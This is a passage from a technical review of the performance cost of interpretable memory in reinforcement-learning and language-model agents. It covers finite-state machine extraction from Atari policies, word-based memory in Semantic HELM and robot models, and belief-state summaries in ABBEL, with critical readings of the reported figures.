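| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 13–14 | both |
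| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 8–11 | both |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | both |

Immediately after insertion, the Breakout agent had lost at least 89% of its score and the Space Invaders agent at least 71%. Fine-tuning reduced these losses to 45–51% and 21–43%, respectively.

Koul and colleagues traced the remaining performance loss to rare situations that the autoencoders reconstructed poorly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks. The converted agent didn't press it, and the game timed out. A full wall is worth 432 points, and the original network earned 341 more, so stalling there accounts for most of the 350 to 396 points that the converted agent lost.

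This can happen because the autoencoders minimise their average error over all the recorded frames, and a situation that comes up once per game hardly affects the average. Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Milani and colleagues point out that a policy learned by imitation is based only on the situations in the example runs.

Longer memory codes would probably not have helped. In Breakout, both 128-digit codes gave lower scores than either 64-digit code, and in Space Invaders the best and worst results came from 128-digit codes. Koul and colleagues report no repeat runs, so chance could explain much of the difference between code sizes.

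### What the original networks had learned

The minimal machines also show what each agent's choices depend on. In Pong, each observation leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the agent needs no memory. The Freeway machine has a single state and always presses Up. In Bowling, the agent ignores the screen and plays a fixed opening sequence of actions, followed by a repeating loop.

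The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing are the only ones in which both memory and observations matter, and the two large losses are in this group, in Breakout and Space Invaders. This fits the result on the small tasks. Boxing is the exception, with a loss of at most three points. But 100 is also the highest possible score in Boxing, so the network may have had more skill than it needed.

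The results for Pong, Freeway and Bowling are therefore poor evidence about the cost of readable memory. The normalised cost is undefined for Pong and Freeway because an agent with no memory can score as high as the black box.

It is also somewhat unclear how good the original networks were. Koul and colleagues compare their scores with published scores for DQN, a well-known agent from 2015, and an LSTM agent. Their Freeway network scored 21, against 30.3 for DQN, and their Space Invaders network scored 1,820, against 23,846 for the LSTM agent. On the other four games, their networks beat both agents.

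These comparisons are only rough. Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, changed the available actions in Pong and Space Invaders, and did not report the conditions under which the published agents played. If those agents faced random starting positions, for example, the scores don't measure the same thing. This hardly matters for Freeway, since an agent that presses Up at every step regardless of traffic has clearly not learned much. It could matter a lot for Space Invaders, because a network that survived much longer would meet more rare situations, and its converted version could lose more points.

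### Atari policies that reduce to fixed sequences

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues found that the agents relied on their observations even less than the minimal machines indicated. They converted networks for seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks, then simplified the unminimised machines with a method they call functional pruning. At each state where the next step depends on the observation, they removed the least-used branch, redirected the agent to the most-used one, and measured the score. They left the branch out if the score held up.

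Removing every branch that depended on the screen did not lower the score on any of the seven Atari games. The machines then played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what the screen showed. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. One Pong machine had a single decision point, which it reached once per round. Its choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and the agent still won 21 points when it always took the same branch.

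Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with R2D2, a newer learning algorithm whose Space Invaders agents scored about 50,000. They could again prune every machine to a fixed sequence, so the earlier result was not due to weak agents.

As they note, a deterministic game always has a fixed sequence of actions that works, because the same actions always produce the same game. The surprise was that trained networks came so close to playing such a sequence. If a network also picks its actions deterministically, a finite-state machine with one state per time step could replay any of its games exactly. The finite-state format itself therefore doesn't reduce performance on these games, and the 2018 losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from errors in the conversion.

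It also weakens the good results. Memory that steps through a fixed sequence works as a clock, much as it does in Reveron-Fonseca's grid world. An agent that keeps its score on such a game after conversion may still do much worse on a task where it has to remember something it saw. When Danesh and colleagues tried stochastic versions of the games, most of the machines' states were not shared between episodes, and the method revealed nothing easy to analyse.

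### Two results for Space Invaders

The Space Invaders score is 1,820 at every stage of Danesh and colleagues' analysis, whereas in 2018 the converted agents lost at least 390 points. One reason could be that their table starts with the converted machine and has no column for the original network, so it would not show any loss from the conversion itself.

In Breakout, for example, the score is 404 throughout, but that doesn't rule out a loss from the conversion. A score of 404 is within the range of the damaged Breakout machines from 2018 and less than the value of one wall. If the network being converted scored close to the earlier 773, the conversion had already lost almost half the score.

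For Space Invaders, a hidden loss is less likely, because 1,820 is exactly what the original network scored in 2018. Danesh and colleagues may have reused that network and converted it more successfully, this time with memory codes of only 32 or 64 digits. The earlier loss would then have been a chance result of one conversion. However, the network they describe has eight filters in its last image-processing layer and the 2018 network had four, so it may have been a different network that happened to get the same score, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

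The R2D2 agents are better evidence that conversion can overcome the fire-button problem. Their Breakout machines scored 758 and 763, which an agent can reach only by getting well into the second wall.

### Losses from minimising

Minimising the finite-state machine should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, and it did on Atari. On Lunar Lander, where the agent fires thrusters to land a craft, minimisation lowered the score from 204.9 to 147 with one code size and from 180.4 to 165 with the other.

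The likely reason is that the transition table is mostly empty. The better machine had 1,389 states and 1,437 observations, or about two million possible pairs, and recorded play covers only a small part of them. The algorithm can merge two states if they agree wherever the table has entries for both, so it guarantees the same behaviour only for pairs in the table. A deterministic game produces only those pairs. Lunar Lander has random elements, so a new episode can produce a pair for which the merged machine's transition is in effect a guess. This explanation is an inference from the method, and Danesh and colleagues don't test it.

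The 28% drop in score from 204.9 to 147 also doesn't really come from making the memory readable, because the Lunar Lander agent can see its position and velocity and so has little to remember. The larger machine keeps the score of 204.9 but has 1,389 states to read.

### A task that changes in every episode

*A²* (Lu and Liu, 2019) applies the conversion to a task that no fixed sequence of actions can solve. A simulated underwater platform has to hold its position against forces that peak at 30% to 50% above its maximum thrust. The strength, period and timing of these forces vary randomly between episodes. The platform can't sense the forces directly, so its controller, a GRU, has to infer them from past movement.

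Lu and Liu converted the controller in two stages. They first gave the observations and actions discrete codes and left the memory continuous, which made performance 31% worse before fine-tuning and about 10% worse afterwards. When they also gave the memory discrete codes, the total loss rose to about 12%, averaged over 1,000 episodes. Readable memory thus seems to account for only about two of the twelve points, with the rest coming from coarser observations and actions. A three-digit action code, which allows 27 different actions, nearly doubled the agent's penalty, but four digits, which allow 81, were enough.

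The 12% loss is small for a task where memory matters. But the converted agent visited 16,931 distinct memory states in 400 episodes, and minimising still left 114 states and 2,047 observations. Lu and Liu couldn't make sense of a machine that size, so they drew a diagram of only the six states that the agent visited in at least 17 of 20 episodes. The 12% loss is for the agent with thousands of states, and nobody has measured how well an agent would do with only the six that people can read.

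### Finite-state controllers since 2025

*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent measurements. Hudák and colleagues want controllers whose performance a computer can calculate exactly, which isn't feasible for a recurrent network. They train an LSTM, record its observations and actions, and fit a second network whose memory is a small, fixed number of nodes. At each step, this network assigns a probability to every node and uses those probabilities to pick the next node at random. The designer chooses the number of nodes, whereas in Koul and colleagues' method the number of memory states in use depends on the data, and a 64-digit code allows about 10³⁰ of them.

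The table shows the results on seven planning tasks. Each figure is an average over the middle half of ten seeds, and negative values mean a drop in performance.

| Task | Original network | Controller with three memory nodes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.54 | 4% |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −48.70 | 1% |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −7.70 | 5% |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −12.71 | 1% |
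| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1% |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1% |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 5% |

The losses are small and fairly consistent. Hudák and colleagues also tried Alergia, an older algorithm that arranges the recorded histories in a tree and merges branches with statistically similar continuations. Its losses ranged from 0% to 10% on the same tasks, so the choice of conversion method can affect performance more than the change of format.

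The 1% losses may be sampling error, because the network's scores are estimates from 512 simulated episodes, while the controllers' scores are exact. A larger problem is that the evidence includes no memoryless network for comparison, so it is unclear whether three memory nodes are enough because the conversion is good or because the tasks need little memory. The controllers are also harder to read than their size suggests, because their actions depend on both the memory node and the current observation. Evade-n17 has about 158,000 possible observations, so a full table of its controller's rules could have about 474,000 rows.

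Performance losses were larger on harder tasks. Hudák and colleagues also trained agents to handle families of environments and scored each controller on the worst member of the family. On one of these tasks, *avoid-large*, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. When they let the second network carry continuous values instead of restricting it to discrete nodes, it matched the original network's performance.

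This test is unusually well controlled because it changes only the form of the memory and keeps the conversion procedure the same. The loss on *avoid-large* therefore comes from the limited memory, not from poor training. In the Atari games, a finite-state machine could have matched the network, but the conversion did not produce one that did.

### Converting compared with training from scratch

Koul and colleagues give no scores for their failed attempts to train finite-state agents from scratch on Atari, so the performance loss from direct training is unclear.

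Hudák and colleagues give numbers for a related comparison of their converted controllers with controllers from *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025), a method that optimises a finite-state controller directly, using a full model of the environment. Each method had one hour per run.

Direct optimisation scored higher than conversion on the two smallest tasks, by about 2% on one (299.24 against 294.68) and 6% on the other. Conversion scored higher on three larger tasks. On *avoid-large*, for instance, conversion averaged −170.53 and direct optimisation −228.42. The gaps were widest on the last two tasks, where conversion scored 0.59 against 0.01 and −86.86 against −2,113.79. But direct optimisation was so slow on these two that Hudák and colleagues had to cut its controllers to a single memory node, which is the same as no memory. Those two results therefore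 reflect the computing budget more than the difficulty of learning with a finite memory.

As with Atari, direct training works on small problems but falls behind as they grow. Some designs combine the two approaches. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes a system by Inala and colleagues in which a teacher program searches for action sequences that solve the task and that a finite-state machine can represent. A student machine then learns from these sequences, so its training examples already take its limits into account.

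### Equations, facts and programs as memory

A readable memory can also consist of symbols, such as variables in an equation or entries in a list of facts. Few studies measure how much performance an agent loses by using such a memory. *Discovering Continuous-Time Memory-Based Symbolic Policies using Genetic Programming* (2024) describes controllers that are evolved equations with memory variables. When velocities were hidden, these controllers still performed well, while equations without memory did poorly. This result shows that memory helped, but not how the equations compare with a black box. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) evolve robot-control programs that keep an internal state, but they compare these with the results of other program-search methods.

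Decision trees with memory seem to be absent from recent work. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) deals with fully observed tasks, and the if-else programs in *DiPRL* (2026) act only on the current state.

*Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) compares a symbolic memory with two black-box networks, an LSTM and a transformer. The agent moves through a grid of 49 rooms and at each of 100 steps answers a question about where some object is. Its symbolic memory is a list of facts such as "Sarah is in the living room", each with the time the agent added it, the time it last used it, and the number of times it has recalled it. With this memory, the agent answered 47.28 questions correctly on average, compared with 9.40 for the LSTM and 11.40 for the transformer. Taken at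 face value, this result means that readable memory improved performance by about 36 points over the better network.

Nearly all of this lead comes from how much each agent had to learn, not from its memory. The networks had to choose among 245 combinations of an answer and a move, and had only 200 episodes to learn the task from scratch. The symbolic agent chose among 27 combinations of ready-made rules for answering, exploring and forgetting, including rules that plan a route over the remembered map. An agent that picked among these rules at random still scored 46.28, so learning added only about one point. A fair test would give the LSTM the same rules to choose from.

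*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tests a language-model agent whose memory is a record kept by a short Python program. The program updates the record after every observation and discards the raw text. A language model proposes changes to the program, and a genetic algorithm keeps the versions that work best. On ten families of text-based household and science tasks, the agent succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often with this record than with its full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3), so a loss of more than about two points is unlikely on these tasks. The program also cut the average amount of text the agent had to process by up to 71%.

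Because the baseline is a full-history agent, the figure measures the effect of condensing the history. The search also aims for programs whose success rate stays within a set margin of that agent's. Chittepu and colleagues have therefore shown that a search can find a compact, readable state for these tasks with little or no loss in success rate. A hand-written program could do considerably worse.

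## A reinforcement-learning agent that stores its memory as words

Semantic HELM, the agent that stored a ball as "miner" and a key as "narrow", is the main test of word-based memory in reinforcement learning. Paischer and colleagues compared it with several black-box agents on five sets of tasks, and it beat all of them on the hardest memory task. This result may not show that readable memory improves performance, because Semantic HELM started with two large pretrained networks, while most of the other agents learned everything from scratch.

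### From image to word to action

Before training, Paischer and colleagues collect the words and word fragments that occur in the vocabularies of both CLIP and a language model. CLIP's text encoder turns each one into a vector, averaged over a few phrases such as "a screen showing a crab". The agent then repeats these steps:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the current image into a vector.
2. The agent retrieves the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector, or the best few words. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a picture of a crab, the words might be "crab", "crustacean" and "seafood".
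3. A language model called TransformerXL processes the new words together with its stored record of earlier ones, and compresses the whole history into one vector.
4. A small image network encodes the current image separately.
5. The policy receives both vectors and chooses an action.

CLIP and the language model stay frozen, so reinforcement learning changes only the small image network and the policy.

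The policy receives the language model's summary of the words instead of the words themselves. This summary is a list of 1,024 numbers and is no easier to read than the hidden state of an LSTM. A person who finds "crab" in the log knows that the word entered the memory, but can't tell whether the summary still reflects it 500 steps later.

### HELM and HELMv2

Two earlier agents have almost the same parts but no readable words. The first is HELM, which Paischer, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning*, built around the same frozen language model, with 257 million parameters. HELM computes the model's input *x* from the pixels *o* of the current image:

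*x* = Eᵀ softmax(β E P *o*)

P is a random matrix, and E holds the language model's word vectors. The formula blends these vectors, and a larger β gives more weight to the best matches. The blended vector has no meaning because P is random, but the language model can still process it.

HELM also fails on the MiniGrid corridor. The images of the ball and the key differ in only a few pixels, and HELM's inputs for them have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Even when β is so large that HELM effectively picks a single word, the chance that the two objects get different words is only about 10%.

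Paischer, Adler and colleagues, in *Toward Semantic History Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this with HELMv2. It replaces the random matrix with CLIP's image encoder, then shifts and scales the encoder's output *z*:

*x* = σₑ × (*z* − μ) ÷ σ + μₑ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of CLIP's image vectors, and μₑ and σₑ are those of the language model's word vectors. The similarity between the ball and the key falls to 0.83, and HELMv2 solves the corridor. Its inputs have the same overall statistics as word vectors but needn't be close to any actual word, so a person can't read them as text.

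Semantic HELM replaces the shift and scale with the retrieval of words. HELMv2 is therefore the nearest thing to a black-box copy of it.

### Results by task

The other baselines were an LSTM agent, a memoryless agent, and Dreamerv2 and Dreamerv3, which learn a recurrent model of the environment and train their policies on its predictions. Paischer and colleagues did not run every baseline on every task.

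| Tasks | Semantic HELM's performance | Memoryless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard MiniGrid tasks | Equal to HELMv2 and Dreamerv3, though Dreamerv3 learned much faster | Can solve them |
| MiniGrid corridor | Equal to Dreamerv3, with faster and steadier learning | Can only guess |
| Eight MiniWorld tasks (simple 3D rooms and mazes) | Equal to HELMv2, below Dreamerv2 | Can solve them in principle |
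| Avalon (3D survival game) | 0.155, against 0.168 for Dreamerv2 | 0.146 |
| Psychlab continuous recognition | Better than every competitor after 10 million steps | Can only guess |

The standard MiniGrid tasks, MiniWorld and Avalon are poor tests of how much readable memory lowers performance, because an agent can do well on them without remembering anything. Memory can still speed up learning on such tasks. In a random maze, for example, HELM's average return after two million steps was 0.185, compared with 0.16 for a memoryless agent. An agent with an LSTM reached 0.05, so its memory apparently made learning harder.

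On Avalon, Semantic HELM scored 0.013, or 8%, lower than Dreamerv2. Dividing that gap by Dreamerv2's lead over the memoryless agent (0.168 − 0.146) gives a normalised cost of 59%. This figure is misleading because neither Semantic HELM nor Dreamerv2 differed significantly from the memoryless agent, so the true denominator could be zero.

Longer training strengthened the case against Avalon as a test of memory. After 50 million steps, the memoryless agent scored 0.200. In the benchmark's original published results, two agents with memory scored 0.199 and 0.203, while the same memoryless design scored only 0.165. The 0.035 difference between the two memoryless scores is larger than the gap between the best and worst agents in the 10-million-step comparison. Avalon does include tasks called "find" and "navigate", for which memory would seem useful, but every agent scored below 0.01 on them,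 so they were too hard to show whether memory helped.

This leaves the corridor and Psychlab. On the corridor, Semantic HELM performed about as well as Dreamerv3, though an agent has to remember only one of two objects. Its lead over the LSTM agent depends on when training stops. The lead was large after two million steps, when the LSTM agent still performed no better than chance. But the LSTM agent solved the task after about five million steps, which would leave Semantic HELM with little or no lead in the final score.

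### The recognition task

In Psychlab's continuous recognition task, the agent faces a monitor that shows one object after another. It must swipe one way if the object has appeared before and the other way if it is new. A correct answer earns 1 point, and an agent that always swipes the same way earns about 30 points. Episodes last about 2,000 steps and usually require the agent to remember up to 50 objects.

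Over five seeds, Semantic HELM scored significantly higher than all its competitors on a task that clearly requires memory. HELMv2 was the only other agent to score above 30. Semantic HELM's result is the study's best evidence that interpretable memory improves task performance.

Paischer and colleagues also say that Semantic HELM needed about 100 times fewer steps than earlier methods, which took billions. This comparison is weaker because the earlier papers scaled their scores to human performance using reference values that are not public, so nobody can check whether the agents reached the same level.

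Other published scores suggest that many black-box agents never learned the task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the DreamerV3 paper, reports that the agents R2D2+ and IMPALA scored 30.0 and 28.6 after 10 billion steps, while DreamerV3 scored 33.8 after 100 million. An agent that scores 30 has gained nothing from its memory, so beating it shows that Semantic HELM learned the task but doesn't show how much performance is lost by making memory readable.

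### Which parts produced the gains

Paischer and colleagues tested variants of Semantic HELM on the corridor. One variant kept the retrieved words but replaced the language model with an LSTM trained from scratch. Combined with the results for HELMv2 and the ordinary LSTM, this gives four cases, all after two million steps:

| Input to memory | Frozen language model | LSTM trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
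| Retrieved words | Solves the task | No better than guessing |
| No words | Solves the task (HELMv2) | No better than guessing |

Success on this task depended on the language model and on an image encoder that could tell a ball from a key, not on storing memory as words. The original HELM had the same language model but lacked such an encoder, and it failed. The ordinary LSTM agent had neither component, so its slow learning is very weak evidence about how readable memory affects performance.

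Paischer and colleagues also tested a variant in which the words no longer matched the images. They took HELMv2's shifted and scaled vector, retrieved the nearest words in the language model's embedding space, and passed those words on as text. Performance dropped sharply, which they take as evidence that the meaning of the words matters.

The HELMv2 experiments suggest the opposite. In them, the team tested an early version of Semantic HELM that mapped CLIP's vectors into the language model's space with a rotation chosen to preserve their meaning. A random rotation worked about as well, so the team concluded that the benefit came from CLIP's ability to tell images apart.

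Both results make sense if the agent only needs to tell the ball and the key apart. A rotation preserves all distances between vectors, so it keeps the two objects equally far apart, but retrieval can erase the difference if both vectors have the same nearest word. Paischer and colleagues don't report how often the mismatched retrieval gave both objects the same word, which would test this explanation.

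Meaning may matter more in Psychlab, where the pictures show everyday things such as dogs, kettles and keys. If CLIP retrieves "dog" each time the same dog appears, the agent only has to notice a repeated word. This can fail because at low resolution CLIP sometimes gave two different objects the same word.

Even then, the benefit may come from better perception rather than better memory. *Gym-V* (2026) compares agents that learn from images alone with agents that also receive captions. The captions helped on all four tasks, including two that last a single turn and so require no memory. On one of these, finding the longest path in an image, the agent without captions made little progress, while the agent with captions came close to the best possible return.

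Two more variants changed the image networks. In one, CLIP replaced the small trained network so that a person could read words for the current image as well as for the past. Performance fell, which is the study's most direct sign that more interpretability can reduce performance. But the change also removed the only image network that could adapt to the task, which could explain the whole drop.

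The other variant sent the trained network's features to the language model instead of words. It also did much worse, but it isn't a fair black-box baseline because the network's features are close to useless until training has shaped them, while CLIP is useful from the first step.

### The closest matched comparison

HELMv2 and Semantic HELM use the same language model, type of policy and training algorithm, and both rely on CLIP. Semantic HELM, which stores its memory as readable words, did not perform measurably worse than HELMv2 on MiniGrid or MiniWorld. On Avalon, Semantic HELM scored 0.155 and HELMv2 scored 0.145, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01. On Psychlab, Semantic HELM performed clearly better.

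However, the agents use different versions of CLIP's image encoder. HELMv2 uses a ResNet-50, and Semantic HELM uses a vision transformer called ViT-B/16. In MiniWorld, the ViT-B/16 recognised shapes and colours, while the ResNet-50 often retrieved unrelated words.

Semantic HELM's performance depends heavily on its encoder. It performed much worse on the corridor task when Paischer and colleagues gave it the ResNet-50, though HELMv2 had solved the same task with that encoder. This suggests that storing memory as words reduces performance when the encoder is weak. HELMv2 passes on the full vector, including small differences between images, while Semantic HELM keeps only the nearest words. The size of the reduction is unclear because the two results come from separate papers that show learning curves without final scores.

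HELMv2's lower score on Psychlab could come from its weaker encoder, its lack of words or both. Testing it there with ViT-B/16 would help separate these explanations, but the team tested variants only on the corridor. In the corridor tests, a stronger encoder did not reliably help HELMv2. ViT-B/16 separated the ball and the key best of the four encoders tested, but another encoder gave the best agent.

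Storing memory as readable words seems to reduce performance only slightly on the corridor task when the encoder is good enough. The Psychlab result is promising, but it does not isolate the effect of the words.

### Running time

Comparing agents by the number of environment steps favours Semantic HELM because step counts don't include computing time, and each of its steps requires a pass through CLIP and the language model. Paischer and colleagues call its running time a current limitation. A run of 10 million steps took about two days on Psychlab with one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, and about 15 hours on Avalon with a faster A100.

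The language model is frozen, which reduces the computation needed for training, so Semantic HELM was still more efficient than Dreamerv2. HELMv2 runs the same language model, so most of the extra time comes from that model and not from making the memory readable.

### Written memory in robots since 2025

CLIP, TransformerXL and the agents that Semantic HELM beat are now old. Recent work on word-based memory has mostly moved to robots that run on vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn images and an instruction into movements. Developers usually train these robots' memory on examples. For instance, *MEM* (2026) trains a robot policy to update a written summary of past events, using example summaries from another language model.

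In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison of memory types. They added different memories to the same pretrained robot model and trained it by imitation on 16 simulated tasks designed to require memory.

| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Best recurrent memory | 22.4% |
| Best word-based memory | 32.7% |
| Best memory of stored image features | 44.5% |
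| Words supplied by the simulator | 84.1% |

The agent scored 11.8 points lower with memories stored as words than with stored image features, losing 44% of what the image memory added. It still scored about 10 points higher with words than with recurrent memories, though Dai and colleagues suspect that the recurrent memories trained badly. The gap between words and image features varied by task. The robot succeeded 93% of the time with words and 87% with image features at picking up a cube a set number of times, but only 6% with words and 67% with image features at copying a winding path around some sticks.

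The result with words from the simulator suggests that much of the loss came from writing the wrong words. But this result overstates what a perfect memory could achieve, because the simulator supplied the correct next subgoal, including image coordinates, which also replaced some of the agent's perception and planning.

In *HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system unrelated to HELM, a real robot arm completed 85.7% of subtasks with written memory, compared with 72.9% when the same design stored key images. The tasks involved counting button presses or tracking which drawers the robot had searched, and this information is easy to put into words. The system also received a list of possible events for each task, so it had less to work out than the agents in RoboMME.

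By November 2026, improvements in how memories are written had apparently closed most of the gap to a perfect memory. *ReflexMem* (2026) reports 92.9% success on RoboMME for a system that verifies the entries in its written memory. That is within about three percentage points of the same system's success rate with ground-truth memory. The 92.9% isn't directly comparable with the 32.7% above, because the newer system also had prepared motion routines.

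Reinforcement learning is still rare in this work. *Heed* (Yardımcı, 2026) lists one robot system trained this way, RMR-VLA, which earns a reward when part of its written memory matches the correct label. Yardımcı proposes another that would reward a robot for following its current instruction, even when that instruction changes partway through a task.

The published tests of Heed come before any of that training, but they show a drop in performance that has nothing to do with what a memory contains. Yardımcı added to a robot's instruction a 500-token note that only repeated that it carried no instruction, and success fell from 82 to 33 out of 100 attempts. After a short round of imitation training with such notes in the input, a version of the robot model with a more complete language model succeeded 88 times out of 100 with the same note, compared with 54 for a version trained without such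 notes. A robot that does badly with written memory may therefore just be unused to long text. No one has yet tested whether the trained robot would use a note that contained something useful.

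## Written summaries compared with the full interaction history

An agent that plays a text game or edits code receives its observations as text. Researchers can therefore run the same language model twice on the same tasks, once with the full interaction history in its context and once with only a summary it wrote itself. Lidayan and colleagues built their system, ABBEL, to make this comparison.

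### One turn of ABBEL

A full-history agent picks each action *a*ₜ from the task instructions and the full history *h*ₜ:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | instructions, *h*ₜ)

Here π is the language model, and ~ means that the agent samples its output. ABBEL calls the model twice per step. The first call rewrites the belief state *b*, using the last action and the observation *o* that followed it, and the second picks an action from the new belief state alone:

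*b*ₜ ~ π(· | instructions, *b*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | instructions, *b*ₜ)

One of their examples comes from Wordle, where the agent has six guesses to find a five-letter word. The secret word is GUARD. After a first guess, presumably CRONY, the belief state lists C, O, N and Y as excluded and puts R in position 1, 3, 4 or 5. The turn then goes as follows:

1. The model reads this belief state and guesses STARE.
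2. The game replies that S, T and E are not in the word, that A is correct in third place and that R is correct in fourth.
3. The model receives the old belief state, the guess and the reply. It writes a new belief state with seven excluded letters, A in position 3 and R in position 4.
4. The agent discards everything else, and the next guess depends only on the new text.

The new belief state drops one fact, that the second letter isn't R. This does no harm, because hardly any English word has R on both sides of a central A. But the agent has to decide what to drop after every observation, before it knows which facts it will need later.

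Lidayan and colleagues added a third condition, in which the agent writes belief states but also keeps the full history. This splits the cost of summarising in two:

full history − summaries = (full history − both) + (both − summaries)

The first bracket is the effect of making the model write belief states, and the second is the effect of removing the interaction history.

### Results without training

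Lidayan and colleagues ran three untrained models on 40 instances of each of five tasks. Two are code-breaking games, Wordle and Mastermind. In two others, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, the agent narrows down an answer by asking questions. In the fifth, it diagnoses a simulated customer's technical problem. This experiment produced the losses of up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

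Each figure is the model's worst result across the five tasks, so the typical loss was smaller. With only forty instances per score, the difference between two scores near a 50% success rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Gemini's 17% loss could therefore well be due to chance, but the losses of 50% and 58% are probably too large to be.

Where the performance loss was large, the agent with both belief states and history usually beat the agent with belief states alone. This suggests that the loss came from the missing history rather than from writing belief states. But when DeepSeek R1 had both, it sometimes did not use its belief state and worked everything out again from the history. In those cases, having both was hardly different from having the history alone.

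Although performance fell, the agents had much less text to process. By step 20, the belief states were on average 21% as long as the full history for DeepSeek V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. On tasks where R1 did equally well with summaries and with the full history, it also generated 24% less reasoning per step with summaries, even though ABBEL called it twice at each step.

### How errors carry forward

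Lidayan and colleagues read the belief states and traced many of the failures to missing facts or wrong updates, most often in Wordle and Mastermind. In one Mastermind game, the code was 4518 and R1 guessed 4517. The feedback was that three digits were in the right place and the remaining digit was not in the code. Together with R1's belief state, this left three possible codes: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 cited feedback the game had never given and concluded that 7 had to come last. Its new belief state listed only 4527 and 4537, and added 1 and 8 to the excluded digits.

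An agent with the full history could have checked the supposed feedback against the record, but ABBEL no longer had one. The result of its next guess would probably contradict its belief state, but it would then have to rediscover the lost facts with a limited number of guesses. Small error rates also compound. If each update had a 5% chance of introducing a mistake, the belief state would still be correct after 11 updates only 57% of the time.

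A single missing fact can ruin an attempt. Chittepu and colleagues, whose agents use a Python program to keep a record, hid parts of that record from the model. On a household task that involves cleaning an object and putting it away, success fell from 73% to 4% when they hid which objects were already clean. The agent found the object, then cleaned it repeatedly until it ran out of steps.

### Training the model to write better belief states

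Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write better summaries, but the reward normally comes at the end of the task, so it is hard to tell which summary update went wrong. Lidayan and colleagues therefore introduced *belief grading*. At each update, the model writes an alternative belief state from the same context, a grader scores both versions, and training favours the better one.

The experiments used two tasks and a model with 7 billion parameters. Combination Lock is a three-character version of Wordle, scored by *regret*, the number of wrong guesses. To grade a belief state, a program uses knowledge of the game and the full record to work out which characters are still possible in each position, and another language model converts the belief state to the same format. The grade is 1 if the two match exactly and 0 otherwise.

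In ColBench, the agent can ask a simulated user up to ten questions about a vague request before writing a Python function, which then faces ten hidden tests. The grader for this task is more general. It measures how well the model can predict the latest observation from the new belief state:

grade = log π(*o*ₜ | instructions, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ₊₁)

Suppose the user has just asked for results rounded to two decimals. If the new belief state mentions this, the model will easily predict the user's message, and the grade will be high.

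The table shows averages over three seeds for Combination Lock and five for ColBench. Peak tokens are the length, in tokens (word fragments), of the longest text the model handled in one step.

| Agent | Combination Lock: regret | Peak tokens | ColBench: share of tests passed | ColBench: share of tasks fully solved | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 | 0.519 | 0.393 | 1,408 |
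| Summaries | 10.8 | 1,050 | 0.455 | 0.314 | 420 |
| Summaries with belief grading | 9.0 | 800 | 0.479 | 0.356 | 601 |

### The "21% to 8%" figure

Lidayan and colleagues write in their introduction that belief grading cut the gap on ColBench from 21% to 8%. Those figures match neither performance measure. As a share of the full-history agent's score, the gap fell from 12.3% to 7.7% in tests passed and from 20.1% to 9.4% in tasks fully solved.

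The headline drop in the gap, from 21% to 8%, seems to start from one measure and end on the other, though even then the first number should be 20%. It may be left over from an earlier version of the results. The mix makes belief grading look better than it was, because it implies that the gap shrank by a factor of 2.6, when the true factor is 1.6 for tests passed and 2.1 for tasks solved. The results section's figure of "about 2x" is fair.

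### Extra supervision as a confound

On Combination Lock, the agent with graded summaries beat the full-history agent by 7%, but this apparent benefit of summaries is confounded by the extra feedback that agent received. At every step, the grader's feedback showed it whether its conclusions were exactly right, and those conclusions are most of what there is to learn in this game. The full-history agent learned only from the final outcome.

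The three possible comparisons therefore measure different things:

- **Full history against ungraded summaries.** Both agents trained on outcomes alone, so this is the best estimate of what summarising costs. The loss was 11% more wrong guesses on Combination Lock and 12% fewer tests passed on ColBench.
- **Ungraded against graded summaries.** Both agents have the same kind of memory, so the difference is the value of the grading. It removed 17% of the wrong guesses and raised the share of tests passed by 5%.
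- **Full history against graded summaries.** The agents differ in both memory and supervision, so the result can't be attributed to either one.

A model with 14 billion parameters gave the same pattern on Combination Lock. Regret was 8.3 with the full history, 9.8 with summaries and 8.3 with graded summaries.

Researchers could separate the effect of grading from the effect of removing the history by applying the same grader to an agent that writes belief states and also keeps the history. Lidayan and colleagues trained such an agent on Combination Lock, but without grading. On ColBench, the full-history agent performed better even though only the belief-state agent had the extra supervision, so equal supervision would probably preserve or widen the gap.

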